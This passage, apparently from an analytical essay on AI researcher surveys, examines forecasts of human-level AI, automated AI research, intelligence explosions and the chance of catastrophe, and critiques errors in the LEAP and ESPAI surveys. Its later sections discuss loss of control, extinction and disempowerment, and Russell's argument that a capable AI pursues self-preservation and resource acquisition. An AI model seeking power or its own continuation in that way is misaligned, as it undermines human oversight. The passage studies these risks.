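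More recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Only 76 of the experts are in the computer science group, and the others work in the AI industry, economics or policy. The institute also sought leading figures in each field, whereas AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at certain venues. LEAP medians are therefore not updates of ESPAI medians, even on the same subject.

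*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the first three rounds of questions, includes forecasts about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The average expert answered 28 percent for the slow scenario and 23 percent for the rapid one, which leaves about half for a moderate scenario between the two.

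What these percentages measure became a matter of dispute. The white paper at first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But panelists had not given the probability of any scenario. They had estimated what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the two numbers can be far apart. To adapt the example in that post, suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 86 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote is

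0.23 × 86 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 35

percent. The calculation also works in reverse. If a panelist with the same view of the panel answered 23 percent, he would think the chance of rapid progress was only about 5 percent.

Probably few panelists reasoned this way. The question filled three and a half pages, mostly with descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. titotal argues that many others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can tell which question a given panelist was answering.

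The institute corrected the text, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid." Ezra Karger of the institute said the error has little effect on the report's main findings. The institute also defended asking about a vote, because researchers can score a forecast of one, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger added that a whole panel's judgment is more trustworthy than that of one stubborn member. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the simpler question. titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probabilities first and then for a forecast that researchers can score. The correction can't recover what the panelists meant, so the 23 percent is at most a rough sign that experts in 2025 thought rapid progress by 2030 less likely than not.

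Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected in a comment on titotal's post that the slow scenario already includes a good deal of progress and that panelists had no option for stagnation. A panelist who expected AI to stall would have had to count that outcome as "slow."

Even a clear forecast for 2030 would not test the speed-up question, because it depends on both when human-level AI arrives and how fast progress is afterward. Someone who is certain that technology would speed up tenfold within two years of HLMI could still think rapid progress by 2030 very unlikely if she expects HLMI in 2045. METR's pilot survey is closer to the speed-up question. Participants assumed that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then estimated the chance that AI progress becomes more than three times faster. The increase is smaller than in the speed-up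 question, threefold instead of tenfold, and only AI has to advance faster.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP panelists' forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If panelists do agree, the experts' median date for AGI is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Someone who held both medians would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of agreement,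 with a median date of 2047.

In most ways this AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI, because it needs no physical skills and is allowed to cost more than a human worker. Yet the experts' median date is slightly later than the 2047 that the 2023 ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI. The dates are not strictly comparable, since the panelists were again forecasting a vote and AGI has to be on sale, not just feasible. But they don't support the idea that a broader group of experts, asked more recently, would expect human-level AI much sooner.

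The panel's expectations have nevertheless risen. The institute had panelists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panelists also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

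## Automating AI research and how much progress depends on researchers

The feedback loop in the explosion argument requires that AI can do AI research and that progress speeds up as the amount of research grows. AI Impacts asked about both in questions that didn't mention an explosion. Respondents expected their own job to be automated later than a surgeon's, and they thought that halving the research effort would have slowed AI progress only moderately.

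### The job of AI researcher

Respondents who dated full automation of labor first estimated when machines could take over four particular jobs. Half of the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, as in the HLMI question. AI Impacts published these medians for 2016, with HLMI for comparison:

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
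|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (in 40 years) |

Respondents who answered in years put an even chance of automating AI research 50 years away, in 2066. Those who answered in probabilities were far more doubtful, giving a median chance of 10 percent that it would happen within the same 50 years.

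Both answers are odd next to the ones for HLMI. An AI researcher's job consists of tasks, such as reading papers, having ideas, writing code and running experiments. HLMI by definition covers all of them, so once it exists, machines can do this job too. For any year *t*, then,

P(AI researcher automatable by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

AI research is only part of what HLMI has to do, so HLMI should not arrive before AI researchers can be automated. The 2016 medians are inconsistent with this, with a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 40 years but a 50 percent chance of automating AI researchers in 50. The gap is wider in the probabilities respondents gave for the next 20 years, which were 10 percent for HLMI and 1 percent for automating AI researchers.

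No individual had to hold both views, because some people dated HLMI and others dated the jobs. But AI Impacts sorted people into these groups at random, so the two sets of forecasts should fit together, apart from some noise. At least one of them must be badly off, and the contradiction doesn't reveal which. (The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is a larger version of the same problem.)

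One likely cause is that naming a job makes people think of its hardest parts, while "every task" stays abstract. Researchers know the hard parts of their own work especially well. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, respondents also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. These answers may reflect real insight into what is difficult for machines, or professional pride. Respondents also seem to have found the AI-researcher question hard to answer. Among respondents asked to answer in years, nearly 10 percent of those who saw the question left it blank, the highest share for any question in this count.

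Between 2022 and 2023, the average forecast time to an even chance of automating AI researchers fell by about 22 years among respondents who gave years, after Grace and colleagues trimmed the most extreme answers at both ends. The 95 percent confidence interval is 9 to 35 years. By the same measure, the time fell by 12 years for HLMI, 6 for surgeons and 3 for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. AI researcher is the only one of the four jobs for which respondents in 2023 expected automation sooner than respondents in 2016 did.

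Even so, the combined 2023 forecast has the order wrong, because it puts an even chance of automating AI researchers later than an even chance of HLMI, which it dates to 2047. Automating AI researchers also comes later than solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, for which respondents put an even chance 27 years away.

For the explosion argument, the order in which machines master tasks matters at least as much as the dates. An early feedback loop requires machines to master research before some other tasks, but the job forecasts imply that research will be among the last to be automated. Taken literally, these forecasts leave no time for a loop before HLMI. However, they place the automation of the researcher's job after HLMI, when machines would by definition already be able to do it.

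### Research tasks

In 2023 AI Impacts added three tasks from the everyday work of AI research to its survey. Each requires the machine to do the work "without more input from humans." Each respondent estimated when four tasks from a list of 39 would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to.

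| Task | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| Download an open-source language model and fine-tune it so that it scores better on a chosen benchmark | 2028 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference | 2035 |
| Given a research question in one sentence, run a study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept | 2042 |

The years for the second and third tasks are based on forecasts of 12 and 19 years in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. These dates are in a sensible order, unlike the job forecasts, because all three tasks are forecast to be feasible before HLMI, which is forecast for 2047.

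It is reasonable to expect some delay between automating the last task and automating the whole job. Part of a researcher's job is finding a question worth asking, and in the task the question is given. A system could also write acceptable papers but cost more than a human scientist, or fail at less formal parts of the job, such as noticing a colleague's suspicious result. But the delay can't logically extend past HLMI, although it does in the surveys.

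The paper-writing task may also be a better guide than the job of AI researcher to when a feedback loop could begin. A system that can turn a one-sentence question into a publishable study could do so thousands of times in parallel, with people supplying the questions. The amount of research would then grow enormously while people still worked as AI researchers. This would speed up AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on the amount of research.

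### Progress with half as much of each input

To gauge how much progress depends on researchers, AI Impacts asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade if only half as much researcher effort had gone into the field, with researchers "of the same quality." Similar questions covered funding, progress in algorithms, and work on the size and availability of training data. In 2016, each person who reached this part of the survey received three of the five questions.

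The question about computing differs slightly because the change it describes is only roughly comparable to a halving. Respondents read that the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 and imagined that it had fallen only by a factor of 5, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If both declines were steady, computing would have cost about twice as much as it really did after five years and about four times as much after ten.

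The medians for lost progress come from AI Impacts for 2016 and from its report on the next wave for 2022.

| Change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 | Answers, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 71 | 25% |
| Slower fall in computing costs | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
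| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% |

Researcher effort has the smallest effect in both years. Computing has the largest, although it ties with algorithms in 2016. In 2023, respondents again thought slower falls in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and they rated researcher effort and algorithms as the two least important inputs. Grace and colleagues nevertheless argued in their preprint that the answers were too similar across inputs to support the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress.

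The percentages add up to 210 in 2016 and 220 in 2022 because the inputs overlap, so they aren't shares of the credit for progress. Funding pays for researchers and computers, and researchers invent the algorithms. According to the 2022 medians, losing half of the progress in algorithms would have reduced AI progress by 50 percent, but losing half of the researcher effort would have reduced it by only 25 percent. Someone who holds both views probably thinks that half as many researchers would still have found well over half of the ideas, perhaps because several teams often work on the same idea at once. If so, doubling the number of researchers would produce much less than twice as many ideas.

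Most respondents also reported that progress in their area had sped up. In 2023, 60 percent said progress was faster in the second half of their time in the area than in the first, and 17 percent said the reverse. In 2016, the figures were 67 and 10 percent. This fits the idea that more inputs speed up progress, but funding, computing power and the number of researchers all grew during those years, so the answers can't show which of them caused the acceleration.

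### From half the effort to a tenfold speed-up

Automated research would add mainly to researcher effort, so these answers allow a rough estimate of what the loop could do. By the 2022 median, half the effort leaves 75 percent of the progress. The simplest way to extend this is to assume that every halving has the same effect. Progress is then proportional to effort raised to some power *a*:

0.5^*a* = 0.75, so *a* = ln 0.75 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.415

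With an exponent of about 0.42, each doubling of effort makes progress a third faster. A tenfold speed-up from effort alone then requires

10^(1/0.415) ≈ 260

times as much effort, or about eight doublings in a row. The result is very sensitive to the answer at the start:

| Progress lost if effort halves | Exponent | Effort needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10 times |
| 40% | 0.74 | 23 times |
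| 30% (2016 median) | 0.51 | 88 times |
| 25% (2022 median) | 0.42 | 257 times |
| 20% | 0.32 | about 1,300 times |
| 10% | 0.15 | about 3.8 million times |

The two survey medians differ by only five points, but the required effort almost triples. With 71 respondents in 2016, the five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Human researchers could not increase their total effort 260-fold, but software might. If copies of AI systems raised total effort a thousandfold, the 2022 exponent would make progress about 18 times faster. Respondents could therefore rate researcher effort as the least important input and still give answers that imply a very large speed-up, if the pattern held.

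That "if" carries most of the weight. Respondents considered a single halving, and the calculation extends their answer through eight doublings in the opposite direction. Other curves fit the same answer just as well. For example, suppose that

progress = 1.5 × effort / (effort + 0.5)

where today's effort and today's pace both equal 1. Half the effort again leaves 75 percent of the progress. But on this curve, no amount of extra effort can make progress more than 1.5 times faster, as might happen if researchers spent most of their time waiting for computers to finish their experiments. The survey answers are compatible with either curve, so they can't distinguish a world where a thousandfold increase in effort speeds up AI 18 times from one where it adds less than 50 percent.

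The answers are also unreliable. Grace and colleagues found many more responses of 0 and 100 percent than they expected, for every input, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the questions. An answer of 100 percent means that with half as many researchers, AI would have made no progress in ten years. Some people who gave that answer may have meant that 100 percent of the progress would have remained. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but a large group of people reading the scale backwards could shift it. The effort question gives 50 and 20 as sample answers, and both medians lie between them, so the wording may also have influenced the responses.

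Respondents judged only AI progress over a past decade, whereas the speed-up question covered technology as a whole after HLMI. The calculation also holds every other input fixed, while a real feedback loop would probably improve algorithms and chip designs too. It assumes "effort of the same quality", so it leaves out the possibility that machines might think faster than human researchers or have better ideas. These omissions make the estimate too pessimistic about a feedback loop, but a shortage of computing power would make it too optimistic.

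### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can supply people's reasons, which survey answers leave out. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics (five PhD students, three professors and a postdoctoral fellow), and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

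The sample is far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14 percent) took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion," eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Although they asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, people who have published on self-improvement probably take it more seriously than the average machine learning author. One author developed the themes alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories for the charts.

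Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects by itself.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual, with no single day on which self-improvement starts working. Sixteen transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth.

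Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two argued instead that AI can already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling which ones are good. AI Impacts' paper-writing task leaves out finding good ideas, which may help explain why respondents expected the job to be automated so much later than the task.

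The interviews partly match the surveys on what constrains progress. Participants mentioned limited computing power most often, in 11 interviews, and survey respondents also rated computing the highest of the inputs. But one company researcher called human time "a very key constraint on progress" that would disappear once AI could judge its own work. That is hard to reconcile with the survey medians, because if human time were the main constraint, halving the number of researchers should have reduced progress by much more than a quarter.

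Participants offered several explanations for the divide between companies and universities. Company researchers said they had watched models improve and skeptics' predictions fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that people who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Others noted that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors. These explanations could all be true, so the divide is weak evidence about which side is right.

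Participants also disagreed about whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who took a recognizable position, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use mentioned competition and scarce computing power, while those who expected release mentioned the need for revenue. The abstract gives the number expecting more internal use as 17 of 25, but the counts in the results section don't add up to that even if everyone with a mixed view is included.

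### Signs of automated research

The interviewers also asked which milestones would show that AI was taking over research. Participants mentioned coding ability most often, in eight interviews. Five mentioned a first demonstration of autonomous research, even an unreliable one, such as an AI system training a small model almost entirely by itself. One PhD student expected that within a year or two AI would find much more efficient ways of pre-training models, which is the first stage of their training.

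Several participants relied on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. They said that 2025 systems could complete software tasks of one or two hours. One company researcher considered 40 hours an important milestone, guessed that it was about five doublings away, and assumed that each doubling takes four months. At that pace, AI would reach it after 20 months, in spring 2027.

In a study published in March 2026, Field and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet improve themselves recursively. They also noted that OpenAI plans to build automated researchers that would improve AI further, and that ICML, one of the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveys, would host a workshop on recursive self-improvement that year. The subject may be losing some of the stigma that academics described.

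The scaling example gives a sense of how much automation an explosion would need. Suppose that people do as much research as before and AI's work comes on top. If AI does a quarter of the total, effort is

1 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33

times the human effort, and with the 2022 exponent, progress is about 13 percent faster. This leaves out any help that AI gives people with the other three quarters of the work, so the true effect could well be larger. If AI's share rose to 90 percent, effort would be ten times the human level and progress 2.6 times faster. To supply 260 times the effort and a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 99.6 percent of the work, which is a fair reading of the words "nearly all" in the argument that AI Impacts put to researchers.

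## How likely researchers think an AI catastrophe is

The surveys have far more answers about the last premise of the intelligence-explosion argument, that the result is catastrophic, than about the earlier ones. In 2023, nearly every respondent estimated how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, and nearly all also got one of three questions about human extinction. The median estimates of the chance of disaster were 5 or 10 percent. The means were higher, from 9 to 19 percent, because a minority of respondents were much more worried than the rest.

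### Five kinds of long-run impact

For the impact question, respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five kinds of impact on humanity "in the long run." The 2016 and 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey, and the 2023 figures come from its page on the 2023 survey.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
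|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 27% | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

The question gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents could also have counted a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The question also assumes HLMI exists, so doubts about whether it will ever arrive should not lower the answers.

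The median for "extremely bad" was also 5 percent in 2016, but the median for "extremely good" was 20 percent, twice as high as in the later waves. The 2023 medians add up to only 75 percent, which is possible because the medians for different outcomes come from different respondents.

The median stayed at 5 percent even though the answers changed considerably. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, while 25 percent gave it no chance. If slightly more people had answered 10 instead of 5, the median would have doubled. By 2023, the share giving at least 10 percent had fallen to 38 percent. About another 20 percent gave at least 5 but less than 10, most of them probably exactly 5, and the median stays at 5 as long as the middle respondent is in this group.

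The drop from 48 to 38 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023 its margin of error is about 4.5 points. The drop is surprising, since over the same period public warnings about AI multiplied and respondents came to expect HLMI much sooner. Some of it may reflect differences in who stayed to the end of the survey. In 2022, 179 of the 738 respondents left this question blank, compared with 74 of 2,778 in 2023. If people with little interest in the distant future were the most likely to quit, the 2022 results overstate how worried researchers were.

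### Optimists who see a chance of disaster

Most respondents were optimistic on balance. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 68 percent thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists also gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. As a share of all respondents, that is

0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

or 33 percent. In total, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so more than half of the people who took the danger that seriously still thought good outcomes likelier. Pessimists were similarly torn, with 59 percent of them giving at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good outcome.

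Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined the five answers into a single score. An extremely good outcome counts as 2, a neutral one as 0 and an extremely bad one as −2, each weighted by its probability. The average score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in their own 2019 survey. Applying the same method to the means for 2022 gives

2 × 0.24 + 0.26 − 0.17 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.29

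and for 2023 it gives 0.39. Researchers were therefore less optimistic in the later waves, though still on the good side of neutral. The scale is generous to AI, because it treats an even chance of flourishing or extinction as neutral, and few people would accept that gamble.

In 2023, 55 percent of the 671 researchers asked said that concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. This is compatible with the other answers, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still think that most public fear of AI is confused.

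### Three questions about extinction

Because "extremely bad" could mean many things, AI Impacts added more specific questions in 2022 about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The first covers any such outcome from "future AI advances." The second covers only outcomes that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." A third, added in 2023, is the same as the first but covers only outcomes within 100 years.

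| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI advances | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Loss of control over AI | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| Any AI advances, within 100 years | – | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

Grace and colleagues point out that these answers are close to those for "extremely bad" impacts. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind involved extinction or something comparable. The medians support this, but the means do not fit as well. The extinction questions don't assume HLMI, so their answers should if anything be lower than the 9 percent mean for extremely bad outcomes, and they are much higher. Suppose that someone holds the 9 and 16.2 percent means and is 90 percent sure that HLMI will arrive. For the remaining cases,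 she would need a chance of catastrophe of

(16.2 − 0.9 × 9) / 0.1 = 81

percent. In other words, she would have to think AI far more dangerous if it never reaches human level.

Some respondents may have classed disempowerment as "on balance bad," which would lower the figure for "extremely bad." The format could also matter, because a person with no firm opinion might start by treating every possibility as equally likely and then adjust. That starting point is 20 percent for one of five outcomes but 50 percent for a yes-or-no question.

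### Why loss of control cannot be the likelier event

If people lose control of AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction. The broad version also includes other routes, such as a virus that terrorists design with the help of an obedient AI system. For any one person, then,

P(catastrophe from loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from any AI advances)

Yet the median was higher for loss of control in both waves.

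The medians of 5 and 10 percent make the inconsistency look larger than it is. Because so many people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of the respondents answer 10 or more. In 2023, the shares answering 10 or more were 47 and 51 percent, a 4-point difference with a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

One of the two explanations AI Impacts suggested in 2022 was noise, since different random groups answered the two versions. This was plausible with 149 and 162 answers, but less so after the same pattern appeared in the much larger 2023 survey. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 points, and the margin of error is 2.3 points if the standard deviation in each group was about 25. Noise would also have to account for more than the 3.2-point gap, because if answers were consistent, the mean for loss of control would be the lower of the two. For example, if researchers believe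 that a quarter of the danger comes from other routes, that mean should have been about 12 percent instead of 19.4.

The other explanation was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. "Future AI advances" gives people little to imagine, while machines escaping human control is a familiar story. That detail makes the event easier to believe, even though it also makes it narrower. The answers to the 100-year version fit this explanation. Its time limit also makes it narrower than the broad version but adds no story, and respondents gave it lower probabilities, as they should for a narrower event.

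Misreading the question could also have made the answers too high. Some respondents may have estimated how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control advanced AI, which is probably a much higher number. This version of the question is the closest to the fear of runaway machines behind the explosion argument, and its answers are the most likely to be too high.

### How a 5 percent median and a 16 percent mean arise together

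AI Impacts' results for the broad version can look contradictory, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2. An invented group of 100 researchers shows how both can be true:

| Chance of catastrophe | Researchers | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 18 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 12 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 11 | 5.50 |
| 80% | 6 | 4.80 |

The median is 5 percent, because the 50th and 51st researchers both give that answer. The mean is 16.15 percent, and 47 of the 100 give at least 10 percent, as in the real survey. The 17 researchers who answer 50 or 80 percent account for almost two thirds of the mean. If they had all answered 10 percent, the mean would be below 8 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

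The real answers surely follow a different pattern, but any set of answers with these results must include a similar minority. The mean is still useful to someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right and wants to weight every opinion equally, including the extreme ones.

### "At least" and "greater than" 10 percent

The abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper reports the widely repeated finding that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as extinction. Those figures are the lowest and highest results from four questions. The share was 38 percent for "extremely bad" impacts of HLMI and 41, 47 and 51 percent for the three extinction questions.

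In the section on extinction, however, Grace and colleagues describe the last three figures as the shares who gave a "greater than 10%" chance. That would be a much stronger result, because many researchers answer exactly 10 percent. In the invented group, 47 researchers give at least 10 percent, but only 29 give more.

"At least 10 percent" must be the correct description, because the median estimate for loss of control was exactly 10 percent. If 51 percent of respondents had given it more than a 10 percent chance, the median would have been higher. A chart in the paper's appendix also labels the figures "10% or higher."

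### Other experts and forecasters

Estimates from other groups are hard to compare with these because they concern different events. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is the most similar. It covered the same five kinds of impact and received 373 answers. The others come from forecasting projects. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, writing with the institute, summarizes the tournament's forecasts about AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what its standing panel, LEAP, predicted in May and June 2026.

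| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming human-level AI | 2% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
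| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100, after slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same, after rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |

Most respondents in 2019 were given a weaker definition than HLMI, which only required AI to beat the median paid worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. This may be part of the reason for the 2 percent, though perhaps only a small part, because Zhang and colleagues gave a smaller group the HLMI definition and found no significant difference in the overall score.

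The tournament's extinction threshold is much stricter than the ESPAI wording. A world where AI rules over eight billion powerless people would count as permanent disempowerment in ESPAI, but not as extinction in the tournament. The tournament question also had an end date. A median of 3 percent for the narrower event is therefore compatible with 5 percent for the broader one. The 3 percent figure is also imprecise because only 29 AI experts gave a forecast. Grace and colleagues quote a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent.

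In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, which made the question more like the ESPAI impact question. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the economy just as profoundly. Under this assumption, the median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6 percent among AI experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. This brought the experts close to the ESPAI respondents, but the superforecasters remained well below them.

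The tournament participants' arguments help explain why extinction seemed so much less likely than mass death. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. Others replied that AI might improve itself until it found a way, and that it might need to succeed only once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

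LEAP's experts estimated the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period, the same scale of disaster as in the tournament's estimates of 12 and 2.13 percent. Their answers depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of one from any cause. In the slow scenario, the figure for AI was 2 percent. Many panelists, both pessimists and optimists, reasoned that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. The gap between the scenarios is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that experts connect speed with danger, since ESPAI did not ask respondents for the chance of catastrophe at different speeds.

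Superforecasters gave higher odds than experts for smaller AI disasters. Forecasting Research Institute panelists also estimated the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70 percent for superforecasters, 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. The superforecasters' low estimates for extinction in 2022 therefore probably had more to do with how hard it is to kill nearly everyone than with a belief that AI is harmless.

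"Catastrophic" can also refer to outcomes much less severe than those in any of the ESPAI questions. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current trends continue. Financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, so a cyberattack could qualify even if nobody died. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The question was about a more severe outcome, but respondents weren't asked how likely it was.

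The highest figure comes from a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, fields that tend to attract people already concerned about these risks. Their median estimate was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

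## Answers on misspecified goals and power-seeking

Fast progress is not harmful in itself, so the argument for danger also depends on its fifth premise, that AI will have the wrong goals and seek power. AI Impacts asked about this premise mainly through a passage by Stuart Russell. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents said the passage described a very important problem or one of the most important problems in the field, but only 31 percent thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Respondents were also much more confident that AI would pursue its goals in unexpected ways than that it would try to gain power.

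### Russell's argument

In the 2014 passage, Russell says the danger comes from a system's ability to make good decisions, not from "spooky emergent consciousness". A good decision here is one that scores well on a utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is. He argues that this function may not match human values, which are very hard to define, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it with its task.

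To explain why a small mismatch can matter so much, Russell describes a system that controls *n* variables but whose objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often push the others to extreme values, which is bad if people care about one of them. Suppose that an AI system runs a factory with a budget of 100, which it divides between output (*x*) and clean air (*c*). People want both, and the value they get is

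*x* + 10√*c*, with *x* + *c* = 100

Their best choice is to spend 25 on clean air and 75 on output, for a value of 125. If the system's instructions cover only output, it spends nothing on clean air and the value falls to 100. Making the system more capable doesn't help, because a more capable system will only find this solution more reliably.

The system sacrifices clean air here because money spent on clean air can't be spent on output. It has no reason to change something that doesn't affect output, such as the color of the walls. Russell's second point makes such conflicts far more common, since a system that seeks ever more resources competes with people for almost everything.

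The passage contains no claim about how fast AI will progress, so a respondent could find it entirely convincing and still expect AI to improve slowly for a century.

### Importance, difficulty and value

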